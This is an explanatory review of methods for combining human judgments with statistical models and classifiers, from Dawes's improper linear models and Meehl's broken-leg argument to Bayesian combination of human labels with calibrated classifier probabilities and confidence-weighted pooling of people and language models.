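If a judge's weights don't have to be right to beat the judge, how much do the weights matter? Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, tried random ones. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear formulas with random weights did better than real judges. The formulas still required someone to know which predictors matter and in which direction, because Dawes coded every predictor so that higher values pointed towards a higher outcome.

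A proper linear model uses the weights that best predict the outcome, usually found by regression. An improper one gets its weights in some other way, such as setting them all equal, fitting them to a judge's predictions or drawing them at random. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared these methods on several tasks. In three of them, the average correlations with the outcome were as follows.

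| Outcome | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois students as judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students (Oregon) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The models of the judges did about as well as models with random weights on the first two tasks and worse on the third. So bootstrapping mostly preserves the expert's choice of variables, their direction, and the habit of adding them up.

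Equal weights do well because a weighted sum changes little when its weights change. Suppose the ideal weights for three unrelated cues, measured on the same scale, are 3, 2 and 1. Predictions from equal weights correlate 0.93 with those from the ideal weights. This correlation is G in the lens model, and equal weights achieve it without any outcome data. G is usually even higher if the cues are positively correlated with one another, as clinical signs often are. Equal weights do worse when one cue should dominate. In the environments that Karelaia and Hogarth studied, the judges matched the ideal weights best when these were equal (a G of 0.91) and worst when each cue outweighed all the smaller ones together (0.80).

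In the last two rows of the table, equal weights even beat regression weights. A regression fits its weights partly to chance patterns in its sample, so some of the fit disappears on new cases. Any benchmark estimated from a sample of cases has the same problem. Regression clearly won in Goldberg's data, which had hundreds of patients to learn from.

### Experts as measuring instruments

Dawes's results suggest that experts are most useful for deciding what to look at. Hillel Einhorn tested this directly in 1972. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. For each slide they rated specific features and then the overall severity of the disease. All the patients had since died, so Einhorn knew how long each had survived. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with survival, and for some pathologists the correlation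 had the wrong sign. A regression on the feature ratings did predict survival.

A formula needed the pathologists to see the features on the slides that bore on survival, but the pathologists could not turn what they saw into a prognosis. Sawyer's review had suggested the same division of labour, and Karelaia and Hogarth's data fit it too. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to identify or assess the cues themselves reached an average r of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for judges who were given the values. The first group was less consistent but matched the right weights better, and also drew on information that the researchers had not modelled. These were different studies with different tasks, so the gap may have other causes.

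Einhorn's design closely resembles the current practice of using a rule to combine a doctor's first reading with a classifier's output. But his pathologists supplied several detailed signals per slide, while most experiments on human-AI teams record one answer and perhaps a confidence rating. If the overall answer is the part that experts do badly, a benchmark that includes only that answer may understate what they could contribute.

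Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch kept the expert's overall forecast and combined it with a formula's. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), they studied five business forecasting situations, including predicting how many shoppers would redeem a coupon. They had forecasts from simple statistical models built on company databases and from the managers responsible. They isolated the part of a manager's forecast that the model's variables could not explain, which they called managerial intuition. This is the same residual that enters C.

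A combination of model and manager beat either one alone in all five situations. On average, the share of variation explained was 0.09 higher than for the better of the two, an improvement of 16%, which puts the better single forecast at roughly 0.56 and the combination at 0.65. Blattberg and Hoch checked these gains on data they had not used for fitting. They also assessed an equal-weight average of the two forecasts, which needs no fitting.

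Whether the half-and-half rule is safe depends on how large the two forecasters' errors are and how strongly they are correlated. Suppose a model's typical error is 10 units, a manager's is 12, and their errors are uncorrelated. The average of the two forecasts has a typical error of 7.8, and the best possible weights would reduce it only to 7.7. If the manager's typical error is 18, the average has a typical error of 10.3, which is worse than using the model alone. Averaging also helps less when the errors are correlated. With typical errors of 10 and 12 and a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of 9.5.

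The main weakness of the half-and-half rule compared with a Bayesian combination is that its weights are the same for every case. A manager gets half the weight whether she has just heard that a competitor is cutting prices or is guessing about a product she has never sold. Later methods let the weight depend on how confident each party is in the particular case. But the half-and-half rule needs no data on past outcomes or confidence, so it is a useful baseline for more elaborate methods to beat.

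### The broken leg

Blattberg and Hoch combined the human forecast with the model on every case. Many people would prefer instead to use the formula by default and let an expert override it when she knows better. Meehl gave the classic argument for this. A formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema this evening, and it is usually right about him. But the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, a fact the formula has no input for. She should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

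An ideal reasoner treats a broken leg as one more signal. Suppose the formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema, or odds of 9 to 1. If a recently broken leg is 200 times as common on evenings when such men stay in as on evenings when they go out, the odds fall to 9 to 200, a chance of about 4%. Now suppose the clinician only has a feeling that he is tired, and that this feeling is twice as common before evenings when he stays in. The odds fall to 4.5 to 1, and the chance that he goes is still 82%. Her feeling is informative, but she should still predict that he will go. Someone who overrules the formula whenever they have extra information will make worse predictions than someone who has none and follows the formula.

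In yes-or-no tasks, an expert who overrules a formula improves on it only if the formula is wrong on more than half of the cases she overrules. Suppose a formula is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and an expert overrules it on 100. If she picks those cases at random, on average she corrects 20 errors and spoils 80 correct answers, so the total falls to 740. To break even, she has to pick cases where the formula is wrong half the time, which is two and a half times its usual error rate.

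Meehl doubted that clinicians could often do this. According to Wikipedia's article *Paul E. Meehl*, he replied that a broken leg is objective evidence, easy to establish accurately, and strongly connected with staying at home. He argued that mental health professionals rarely have evidence this clear, so they can rarely justify setting aside a valid formula. The 136 comparisons support him to some extent. If broken legs were common and clinicians recognized them reliably, clinicians with extra data should have beaten the formula more than 8 times. The evidence is indirect, though, because in most of those studies the clinicians made their own predictions without seeing the formula's.

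Evidence from economics is more favorable to human adjustment. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston article, compares four prominent forecasters who adjusted the output of their economic models with three models run mechanically. It also compares forecasts from the same models with and without adjustment. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate more often than not, with significant exceptions. One likely reason is that economists regularly learn of events, such as a change in tax law, that are too rare or irregular for a statistical model to include, and can check them in the news. Such events resemble the broken leg in Meehl's example more closely than a clinician's impression of a patient does.

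## Combining a human's answer with a classifier's probabilities

Blattberg and Hoch's half-and-half rule gives the manager's forecast the same weight in every case. A classifier allows the weight to vary, because it assigns every possible answer a probability that differs from picture to picture. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, combined these probabilities with a person's answer. The person gives only a label, such as "dog", because people find their own confidence hard to judge and rating it takes time.

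### Bayes' rule with the classifier as the prior

The method treats the classifier's probabilities as the prior and the person's label as a new signal. It needs two ingredients. One is the classifier's calibrated probability for each class, mⱼ. The other is the person's *confusion matrix*, a table showing how often the person gives each label to pictures of each true class. Its entry φᵢⱼ is the chance that the person gives label i when the true class is j. If the person's label is i, then

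P(class j | label i, m) = φᵢⱼ mⱼ / Σₖ φᵢₖ mₖ.

The sum at the bottom makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the person says "dog", and the classifier strongly favours "bear".

| Class | Classifier's probability | Chance that the person says "dog" for this class | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.52 |
| Dog | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.036 | 0.41 |
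| Cat | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.07 |

The classifier's odds are 22.5 to 1 for a bear over a dog. The person answers "dog", which they say 18 times as often for dogs as for bears. This cuts the odds to 1.25 to 1, so the combined answer is still "bear", but narrowly. The result depends on the kind of mistakes the person makes. If this person called half of all bears "dog", the same answer would leave the probability of a bear at 91%.

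Multiplying the two numbers assumes conditional independence. A later section deals with correlated errors.

### Estimating the error rates and the temperature

Counting the person's answers gives a good estimate of the confusion matrix if there are enough pictures whose true classes are known. But with 16 classes the matrix has 256 entries, and many of the mistakes are rare. If the person has labelled two bears and called neither of them "dog", the estimate for that entry is zero. This would rule out "bear" every time the person said "dog", however high a probability the classifier gave it.

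Kerrigan and colleagues avoid this with a Dirichlet prior, which acts like a set of imaginary pictures the person has already labelled. Suppose the prior contains ten imaginary dogs, with nine labelled "dog", half of one labelled "cat" and the other half labelled "bear". If the person then labels two real dogs, one correctly and one as a cat, her estimated accuracy on dogs is 10/12, or 83%, whereas the real labels alone would give 50%. The imaginary labels matter less as real ones accumulate. They set the prior so that its most likely accuracy matched the classifier's accuracy on its training pictures, which required no human labels.

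The classifier's probabilities need correcting too, since modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. *Temperature scaling* raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. The classes keep the same ranking, so the classifier's answers and accuracy do not change.

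Suppose the network's raw output for the picture was 99.4% bear, 0.2% dog and 0.4% cat. Applying a temperature of 2 means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which gives the 90%, 4% and 6% in the table. Without this step, the combined probability of a bear would have been 96% instead of 52%, and the person's label would have had little effect.

Kerrigan and colleagues fit the temperature to labelled pictures, starting from a prior centred on about 1.65 because classifiers are usually overconfident. They also prove that, if conditional independence holds, the average error in the product is at most the error in the confusion matrix plus the classifier's remaining calibration error. More labels can make the confusion matrix error as small as one likes, but the calibration error may persist because a single temperature can't correct a network that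 is overconfident about bears and underconfident about cats. Gupta, Jain and colleagues, in *Take Expert Advice Judiciously*, calibrate the classifier separately for groups of cases before combining it with expert labels.

### Learning without true labels

In many fields nobody knows the true answers, or finding them is expensive. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore also offer a version that learns from the human labels and the classifier's probabilities alone. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure for fitting models with missing data. EM first uses the current confusion matrix and temperature to calculate the probability of each class for every picture. It then treats those probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates the matrix and the temperature. The picture in the example would count as 0.52 of a bear, 0.41 of a dog and 0.07 of a cat, all labelled "dog" by the person.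 EM repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene introduced the approach in 1979 for observers with unknown error rates. Their model gives every observer a confusion matrix. Kerrigan and colleagues replace the classifier's matrix with a temperature parameter.

This substitution makes the problem much easier. When two observers give yes-or-no labels and nobody knows the truth, there are five unknowns, namely the share of true "yes" cases and two error rates for each observer. The data supply only three independent numbers, because the frequencies of the four possible label pairs add up to one. Many sets of error rates would fit equally well, so estimating them requires more information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to classify code comments and started EM from 400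 examples that people had labelled, with a prior that favoured correct answers. A classifier whose probabilities are roughly right provides similar information.

In the image experiments described below, the EM version needed more human labels than the supervised one, but it learned combinations that beat both the person and the classifier. However, it cannot detect a mistake that the two share. If the person and the classifier both mistake huskies for wolves, EM treats their agreement as evidence that the pictures show wolves.

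### Results on two sets of pictures

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two existing sets of human labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, each labelled by about 50 people. ImageNet-16H has photographs in 16 classes, distorted by four levels of noise. The researchers drew one human label at random for each picture, so the "person" in the results is an average crowd worker whose confusion matrix blends many people's habits. They fitted the combination on 70% of the pictures and tested it on the rest, repeating this over 25 random splits. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for the four classifiers on CIFAR-10H and for one of the two networks on ImageNet-16H.

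| Pictures and classifier | Person | Classifier | Both labels only | Label and raw probabilities | Label and calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-110 | 4.62 | 11.28 | 4.70 | 4.40 | 3.83 |
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-164 | 4.62 | 6.10 | 4.71 | 3.05 | 2.78 |
| CIFAR-10H, PreResNet-164 | 4.62 | 5.00 | 4.36 | 2.90 | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10H, DenseNet | 4.62 | 3.25 | 3.39 | 2.22 | 2.01 |
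| ImageNet-16H, VGG-19, least noise | 9.99 | 11.10 | 6.78 | 7.52 | 6.03 |
| ImageNet-16H, VGG-19, more noise | 14.07 | 12.58 | 9.01 | 9.02 | 7.89 |
| ImageNet-16H, VGG-19, still more noise | 22.99 | 15.51 | 14.07 | 12.59 | 11.62 |
| ImageNet-16H, VGG-19, most noise | 39.76 | 22.07 | 21.89 | 19.45 | 19.63 |

The calibrated combination made fewer errors than either the person or the classifier alone in every row. Adding ResNet-110's probabilities cut the person's errors by about a sixth, even though ResNet-110 alone was wrong more than twice as often as the person. In their introduction, Kerrigan and colleagues give slightly higher errors for two of these combinations, 2.85% instead of 2.78% with ResNet-164 and 6.62% instead of 6.03% with VGG-19 at the lowest noise, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

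The labels-only column shows the results when the researchers discarded the classifier's probabilities and used a confusion matrix for each party. On CIFAR-10H this gained almost nothing, much as the referee who saw only the doctor's and the classifier's answers could not improve on the classifier. On ImageNet-16H, with thousands of labelled examples, the labels-only method did better. At the lowest noise level it beat the raw probabilities, so using overconfident probabilities can be worse than using none.

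Ten labelled pictures were enough for the combination to beat both the person and the classifier, and for most of the gain in calibration. With ResNet-110, the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy was 5.2 percentage points before temperature scaling, 3.0 after fitting on ten pictures and 3.0 after fitting on 5,000. The temperature is a single number, so a few examples are enough to estimate it. But ten pictures contain almost no information about a table of 100 error rates, so those estimates must have come mostly from the prior.

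A prior that expects an accurate person suits CIFAR-10H better than the noisiest pictures, where people were wrong about 40% of the time. On those pictures, with GoogLeNet as the classifier and ten labelled examples, the calibration gap was 11.3 points for the combination and 6.8 for the classifier alone. With 5,000 examples, the gaps were 8.0 and 6.5 points. Ten labels are too few for anyone who wants to make decisions using the probabilities and not only the top answer.

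### Why equally accurate classifiers combine differently

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much a classifier adds to a person. Kerrigan and colleagues explain this with the *confidence ratio*, the odds that a predictor gives to the true class, y. For the classifier, it is

rₘ = m_y / (1 − m_y).

The person's ratio comes from the confusion matrix. If she gave label h, it is

rₕ = φₕ_y / (1 − φₕ_y),

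where φₕ_y is the chance that she gives that label to pictures of the true class. Their theorem states that the combination's accuracy is at least the probability that rₘ ≥ 1/rₕ.

Suppose the doctor from earlier sections answers yes or no to whether a scan shows a tumour, and is right on 70% of scans, both with and without tumours. Her answer multiplies the odds of the truth by 0.7/0.3 when she is right and by 0.3/0.7 when she is wrong. The combined answer is therefore correct if the classifier gives the truth a probability above 30% when she is right, or above 70% when she is wrong. In other words, the combination follows the classifier unless the classifier's confidence is below the doctor's accuracy.

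Suppose two calibrated classifiers are each right on 80% of scans. The first is always 80% confident, so the combination always uses its answer and also scores 80%. The second, from the earlier worked example, is 95% confident on half of the scans and 65% confident on the other half. The combination uses the doctor's answer on the 65% half and reaches the 82.5% benchmark calculated in that example.

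Classifiers that give identical answers can also produce different combined results if some are poorly calibrated. Kerrigan and colleagues changed only the temperature of one network, which left its accuracy the same, and combined each version with the same human labels. At very low temperatures, the network put nearly all its probability on one answer, and the combination's error rate approached the network's own. At very high temperatures, its probabilities were nearly equal, and the error rate approached the person's. The calibrated version in between did better than either extreme. Such decisions can be close, as the bear picture shows. If the classifier had given bear 85%, dog 6% and cat 9%, its answer would still have been "bear", but the combined answer would have been "dog", at 51% to 40%.

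When there are more than two classes, the theorem can undercount the pictures that the combination gets right. In the original bear example, the classifier's ratio for the true class is 9, but the person's "dog" label requires at least 19, so the picture does not count as a success under the theorem. The combination is still correct, because the classifier's most likely wrong class was "cat" and the person's was "dog".

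The theorem's test can also be passed when the combined answer is wrong. The proof assumes that the chance of the person giving this label to an item from any wrong class is at most 1 − φₕ_y, which fails for someone with a strong bias. Suppose a person says "dog" for 90% of dogs and 80% of bears, and the classifier gives a picture of a dog a 30% chance of being a dog and a 70% chance of being a bear. The person's ratio is 9 and the classifier's is 0.43, which passes the test, but the products are 0.27 for dog and 0.56 for bear, so the combined answer is "bear". An alternative inequality in the paper's appendix avoids this problem by comparing the true class with the strongest competing class for the person and for the classifier separately.

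### Retests with shared and separate information

The 2021 networks are now old, and the results matter mainly as a demonstration of the method. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested the method's advice to calibrate the classifier first, repeating the experiment with VGG-19 on ImageNet-16H at the lowest noise level and a range of temperatures. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combination, and results on CIFAR-10H were similar. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the person and the classifier saw the same pictures, so the formula counted some of the evidence twice.

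To check this explanation, they used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images with patient records, and trained further models to simulate four kinds of people with different information. One kind saw the same image as the classifier, one saw a cruder version, one saw the image and the patient's details, and one saw only the patient's age, sex and where on the body the lesion was. The best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination on all three measures, including accuracy, for the person without the image, but the worst-calibrated classifier gave the most accurate combination for the person who saw the same image.

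Nalisnick and colleagues then corrupted the simulated people's answers with random errors or a bias towards one diagnosis. In 55 of 56 comparisons, the best-calibrated classifier still gave the best combined probabilities only when the person's information was separate. The simulated people are a limitation, because real dermatologists see both the lesion and the patient and use that information differently from a neural network.

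These findings fit the 2021 results. Temperature scaling beat the raw probabilities in seven of the eight rows in the table above, so calibrating an overconfident network is better than leaving it alone. But if the person and the classifier share information, the best temperature for the combination may differ from the best one for the classifier by itself, so a sensible way to choose the temperature is to test the combined answers on labelled cases.

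### Asking several people

To include more people, the formula multiplies in one entry from each person's confusion matrix. If a second person with the same error rates also says "dog" in the bear example, the products become 0.00225 for bear, 0.0324 for dog and 0.0006 for cat, and the probability of a dog rises to 92%. This increase is justified only if the two people's mistakes are independent. If a bear's odd pose misleads both people, the second label adds much less information.

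Singh, Jain and Jha proposed this extension in 2023 and found that adding people sometimes lowered accuracy. An ideal reasoner would not expect an extra label to lower its accuracy, but the formula can lose accuracy because it relies on estimated error rates and assumes independence. Whether adding people helps therefore depends on which people are asked.

Asking people also costs money, and a hospital cannot collect every doctor's opinion to find out which ones it needed. *PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses whom to ask before collecting any labels. It predicts each person's label from the classifier's probabilities and that person's confusion matrix. In the bear example, the chance that the person says "dog" is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10, or 8.7%. The method then uses each person's most likely label to estimate how much that person would improve the combined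 answer, and selects only those who seem worth the cost.

Mallela and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H with groups of 5 to 15 people and deliberately weak classifiers, which were right on 57% and 43% of pictures. The predicted labels matched the actual ones only 25% to 35% of the time, yet the method was about as accurate as one that had everybody's labels before choosing, and much cheaper. One reason may be that it gives almost no value to anyone who is right less than half the time, so much of the selection depends on general reliability rather than the particular picture. The people were simulated, with labels drawn at random to match a chosen accuracy, and the costs were random numbers. Real colleagues who trained together would share more mistakes than these simulated people.

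Other recent methods drop parts of the formula. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025), the classifier supplies a short list of possible labels and a selected group of experts chooses from it. *L2CU* (2026) sorts annotators into profiles by their typical mistakes and trains a neural network for each profile to combine the picture with the person's label. A trained network can learn correlations between the person's errors and the classifier's, which the formula assumes don't exist, but it usually needs more data. In the 2021 experiments, a logistic regression with more parameters than the formula outperformed it on ImageNet-16H only after several hundred labelled examples.

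### Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of the labelling that researchers once paid crowd workers to do, which raises the same question of whether to keep the probabilities. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) pooled the answers of several language models. Keeping each model's probabilities over the possible answers, instead of only its top answer, raised the accuracy of majority voting by 8.4 points. Weighting the models by reliability, which EM estimated without any correct answers, added another 5.5 points and brought accuracy to 76.9%. This was 2.0 points better than the best single model and about as good as using weights fitted to correct answers. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found a similar benefit in three sets of social-science texts. Statistical estimates that combined a model's labels with human labels were more efficient when they kept the model's probabilities.

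In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, the language models' combined probabilities were much less trustworthy than their combined answers. The models agreed on wrong answers more often than independence would predict, and the pooled probabilities were strongly overconfident. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that models with similar training data and designs violate the independence assumption behind Dawid and Skene's method and the main methods based on it. It also warns that overconfident models dominate a simple pool, and cites a 2024 result in which fitting a separate temperature to each model before pooling cut calibration error by 46%. This can correct each model's overconfidence, but it doesn't prevent the pool from counting evidence the models share more than once.

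Human ratings can improve results even when the AI is more accurate overall. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared human and AI ratings of the same examples. The AI was right on 87.7%, individual people on 75.1%, and a majority vote of people on 80.6%. Where the AI's confidence was low, its accuracy dropped to 60.5%, while people's was 71.3%. Using the human ratings there and the AI's elsewhere gave significantly better results than the AI alone. This is close to the 2021 formula's rule for yes-or-no questions, which uses the person's answer when the classifier's confidence is below the person's accuracy.

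All of these methods discard what the person knew about her own certainty. Someone who is sure that she sees a dog and someone who is guessing both answer "dog", and the confusion matrix does not distinguish them. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a combination based on a single human label therefore generally cannot preserve the human's calibration, even if it preserves the classifier's. In their simulation, the best possible use of the label left no calibration gap across the groups of cases that the classifier could tell apart. Across the groups that the person could tell apart, the average gap was 9 points when the person's and the classifier's information overlapped and 14 points when it was independent.

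## Combining two confidence reports

A confusion matrix discards certainty, but a researcher can easily record it by asking whether the person's confidence in a label is low, medium or high. Using the answer is harder, because the person gives one word about one label, while the classifier gives a probability for every label. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda, Kerrigan and Smyth, 2022) presents a model that handles both kinds of report. The model also estimates from the data how strongly the person's and the classifier's judgments are correlated, instead of assuming conditional independence.

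### Hidden scores behind both judgments

The model assumes that each party has a hidden score for every possible label, and that a higher score means stronger evidence. For each label, the person's score and the classifier's score come from a bivariate normal distribution, a bell curve for two quantities. The average scores are aₕ for the person and aₘ for the classifier if the label is true, and bₕ and bₘ if it is wrong. The gap a − b measures how well a party tells the right label from the others, and σ measures how noisy its scores are.

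The remaining parameter, the *latent correlation* ρ, measures how strongly the two scores for a label rise and fall together for reasons other than the true label. If a dark patch makes a dog look like a bear to both parties, both give "bear" a high score. Shared errors like this make ρ positive.

A logistic function then maps each score to a value between 0 and 1, and the model rescales these values so that they sum to one across the labels. The researcher sees the resulting probabilities for the classifier, but only a label and a confidence rating for the person.

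Suppose a person's hidden scores for a picture are 1.5 for bear, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for cat, which become 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 after squeezing and rescaling. People don't always name their top candidate, so the model converts these numbers into the probability of each label, using a temperature that sets how closely the choice follows the numbers. With a temperature of 0.05, this person says "bear" 72% of the time and "dog" 28% of the time. The confidence rating depends on the number for the chosen label. If the cut-offs are 0.35 between low and medium and 0.60 between medium and high, 0.45 usually produces "medium". Another parameter makes ratings near the cut-offs somewhat random.

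Only some pictures have known labels, so the researcher infers the rest with a simulation method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It draws many sets of values for the parameters and the unknown labels, favouring sets that fit all the observed labels, ratings and probabilities. A picture's probability of being a bear is the share of draws in which it is a bear. If the person says "dog" with high confidence, most draws will give "dog" a hidden score well above the rest, which can outweigh a classifier that leans towards "bear". A "low" rating carries much less weight.

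The model uses one set of human parameters for all participants because the data held few judgments from each person. A "high" confidence report from a cautious participant therefore counts the same as one from a bold participant.

### What the ratings and probabilities added

Steyvers and colleagues tested the model on 4,800 ImageNet-16H pictures, made from 1,200 photographs at four noise levels each. Each of 145 participants classified 200 pictures and rated their confidence, giving 28,997 classifications in total. Five neural networks classified the same pictures. The researchers retrained each network on noisy pictures to four different degrees, so that some versions performed worse than the participants and others better.

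At the lowest noise level, the latent correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, lower than between two people (about 0.7) or two networks (0.65 to 0.75).

The researchers then removed parts of the model to measure how much each contributed. These parts were the human ratings, the networks' probabilities, and an error model that corrects habitual mistakes with particular labels, much as a confusion matrix does. The table gives the accuracy of a person paired with a network on new pictures, averaged over the five networks.

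| What the combination used | Least noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Labels and error model | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| Labels and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Labels and machine confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Labels, error model and machine confidence | 92.8% | 73.8% |
| All three | 93.3% | 74.8% |

On the noisiest pictures, the full model gained 11 points over the labels alone. Machine confidence had the largest effect, about two and a half times that of human confidence on the log-odds scale, probably because it covers all 16 labels. Human confidence ratings added 5 points to the labels alone, but only 1 point to a combination that already had the error model and the networks' probabilities. Even so, a rating takes only one extra question, while an error model needs labelled examples of each class.

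### When a person and a machine beat two of a kind

Steyvers and colleagues also worked out when a mixed pair should do better than a pair of people or a pair of machines. Under their model, the accuracy of any pair is

A = ∫ Φ(x)ᴸ⁻¹ φ(x − r) dx,

where L is the number of labels. The formula is the chance that the true label gets the highest combined score. The variable x stands for the true label's score, which follows a bell curve φ centred on r. Φ(x) is the chance that one wrong label scores below x, and all L − 1 wrong labels have to.

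Everything about the two parties enters through r, the distance between the true label's average score and a wrong label's, in units of noise. If wrong labels average zero and both parties have noise σ, then for two people

r_HH = (aₕ/σ) · √(2 / (1 + ρ_HH)),

and for a person and a machine

r_HM = (1/σ) · √((aₕ² + aₘ² − 2ρ_HM aₕaₘ) / (1 − ρ_HM²)).

The formula for two people also applies to two machines, using aₘ and ρ_MM. These expressions have no term for the three-step rating scale, so they describe a reasoner who sees both parties' full scores, although a person's rating reveals less than the full score.

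The doctor is right on 70% of scans and the classifier on 80%. With two labels, the accuracy formula simplifies to Φ(r/√2). Steyvers and colleagues used latent correlations of 0.33 between a person and a machine, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two machines. If those values held for scans, combining two such doctors would give 72% accuracy, two such classifiers 82%, and the doctor and the classifier 81%.

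The mixed pair beats the doctor alone and the classifier alone, so it has complementary performance as defined earlier, but it does not beat two classifiers combined. Steyvers and colleagues reserve "complementarity" for a mixed pair that is more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This test is stricter because two judges of the same kind already do better than one unless their errors are identical. It also compares teams with the same number of judgments, which is fair when a hospital could run a second classifier instead of adding a doctor's judgment.

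A somewhat better doctor would pass the test. With the 80% classifier, a mixed pair beats both two classifiers and two doctors if the doctor's accuracy is between about 73% and 86%. Below that range, a second classifier is more useful than the doctor, and above it, a second doctor is more useful than the classifier. If the doctor's and the classifier's scores were uncorrelated, the range would widen to 64% to 96%.

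Steyvers and colleagues also found this pattern in their experiment. Across 320 comparisons that varied the noise, the retraining and the networks, human-AI pairs did best only when the person and the network had fairly similar accuracy. Pairing a person with AlexNet, an early and weak network, did not always beat pairing two people.

Under the formula, a higher correlation between person and machine lowers the mixed pair's accuracy only while ρ_HM is below the ratio of the weaker party's a to the stronger party's. For the doctor and the classifier, this ratio is 0.62. At exactly that correlation, the best combination is the classifier's answer alone.

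As Byun and Wilder (2026) point out in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, these calculations treat the accuracies and correlations as known. Byun and Wilder compared people and language models on forecasting and social-science questions and found positively correlated errors. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might miss reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

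### Logistic regression on signed confidence

A much simpler model comes from taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule in odds form, which turns the multiplication of odds into addition. Suppose the doctor says "tumour" with 70% confidence and the classifier says "clear" with 80% confidence. Their log-odds for a tumour are +0.85 and −1.39, which add up to −0.54, a probability of 37%. This is the figure that the table of 1,000 scans gave for such cases. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, keep the addition but learn from data how much weight each party deserves:

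p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + βₕxₕ + βₘxₘ))).

Here p is the probability that the first of two options is right. Each x is a party's confidence, positive if the party chose the first option and negative if it chose the second. If the confidences are calibrated log-odds, the prior is even, and the errors are independent, Bayes' rule is this formula with β₀ = 0 and both weights equal to 1. When these conditions fail, the fitted coefficients partly compensate. An overconfident party gets a smaller weight, and β₀ can account for an uneven prior. Each additional judge adds one term.

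Yáñez and colleagues tested the method on BrainBench, a set of questions about neuroscience results. Each question pairs an original abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, changed the findings but kept the text coherent. The study's 171 neuroscientists each judged three of 100 such pairs and rated their confidence with a slider, giving 503 usable judgments. The machines were three sizes of Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023. Each chose the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is for the model, and the difference in perplexity served as its confidence.

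The neuroscientists were right on 63.2% of their low-confidence judgments, 66.5% of their moderate-confidence judgments and 81.9% of their high-confidence judgments, or about 70% overall. The three language models did somewhat better. Yáñez and colleagues fitted the regression on 99 abstract pairs, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every pair. Adding a person improved every team of one, two or three language models.

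That gain depended on confidence. When the researchers replaced every confidence value with 1, so that only the choices counted, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams of language models alone. But on the noisy photographs, removing confidence made no difference to human-machine teams. In the journal version, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the networks' probabilities, which bunch near the top of the scale. A regression on raw probabilities barely distinguishes 99% from 99.9%, although the odds differ tenfold. The hidden-score model works on a logistic scale, which preserves such differences. This may be why machine confidence helped so much in the 2022 experiment on the same photographs.

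The published version also finds that a neuroscientist was a better partner for a language model than a second language model was. This meets half of the stricter test, since the experiment did not include pairs of neuroscientists.

The regression was more accurate than the hidden-score model on BrainBench and ran in seconds, while the hidden-score model took 12 to 13 days. A reasoner who knew the joint distribution would be at least as accurate as a regression on the same signals, so the hidden-score model did not fully capture that distribution. Yáñez and colleagues suspect that it lost information when they reduced the 100-point slider to three levels to fit it. They also based its estimates on only 75 simulated draws, which is few for a model with so many unknowns.

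### Following the more confident party

The simplest rule, which needs no fitting, is to take the more confident judge's answer when two judges disagree. It comes from research on human pairs. In 2010 Bahador Bahrami and colleagues had two people look for a faint visual target and settle their disagreements together. The pairs outperformed their better member, apparently because they shared how confident they were. In 2012 the psychologist Asher Koriat collected answers and confidence ratings from people working alone, matched people of similar reliability into virtual pairs, and took the more confident answer each time. These pairs also outperformed their better member.

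Following the more confident judge gives exactly the Bayesian choice when there are two options with an even prior and both judges are calibrated and make independent errors. When the judges disagree, the combined log-odds are then the sum of a positive and a negative number, and the sum takes the sign of the one with the larger magnitude. In the earlier example with both confidence reports, this means following the doctor only when she is sure and the classifier is unsure. This rule reached the 85% benchmark.

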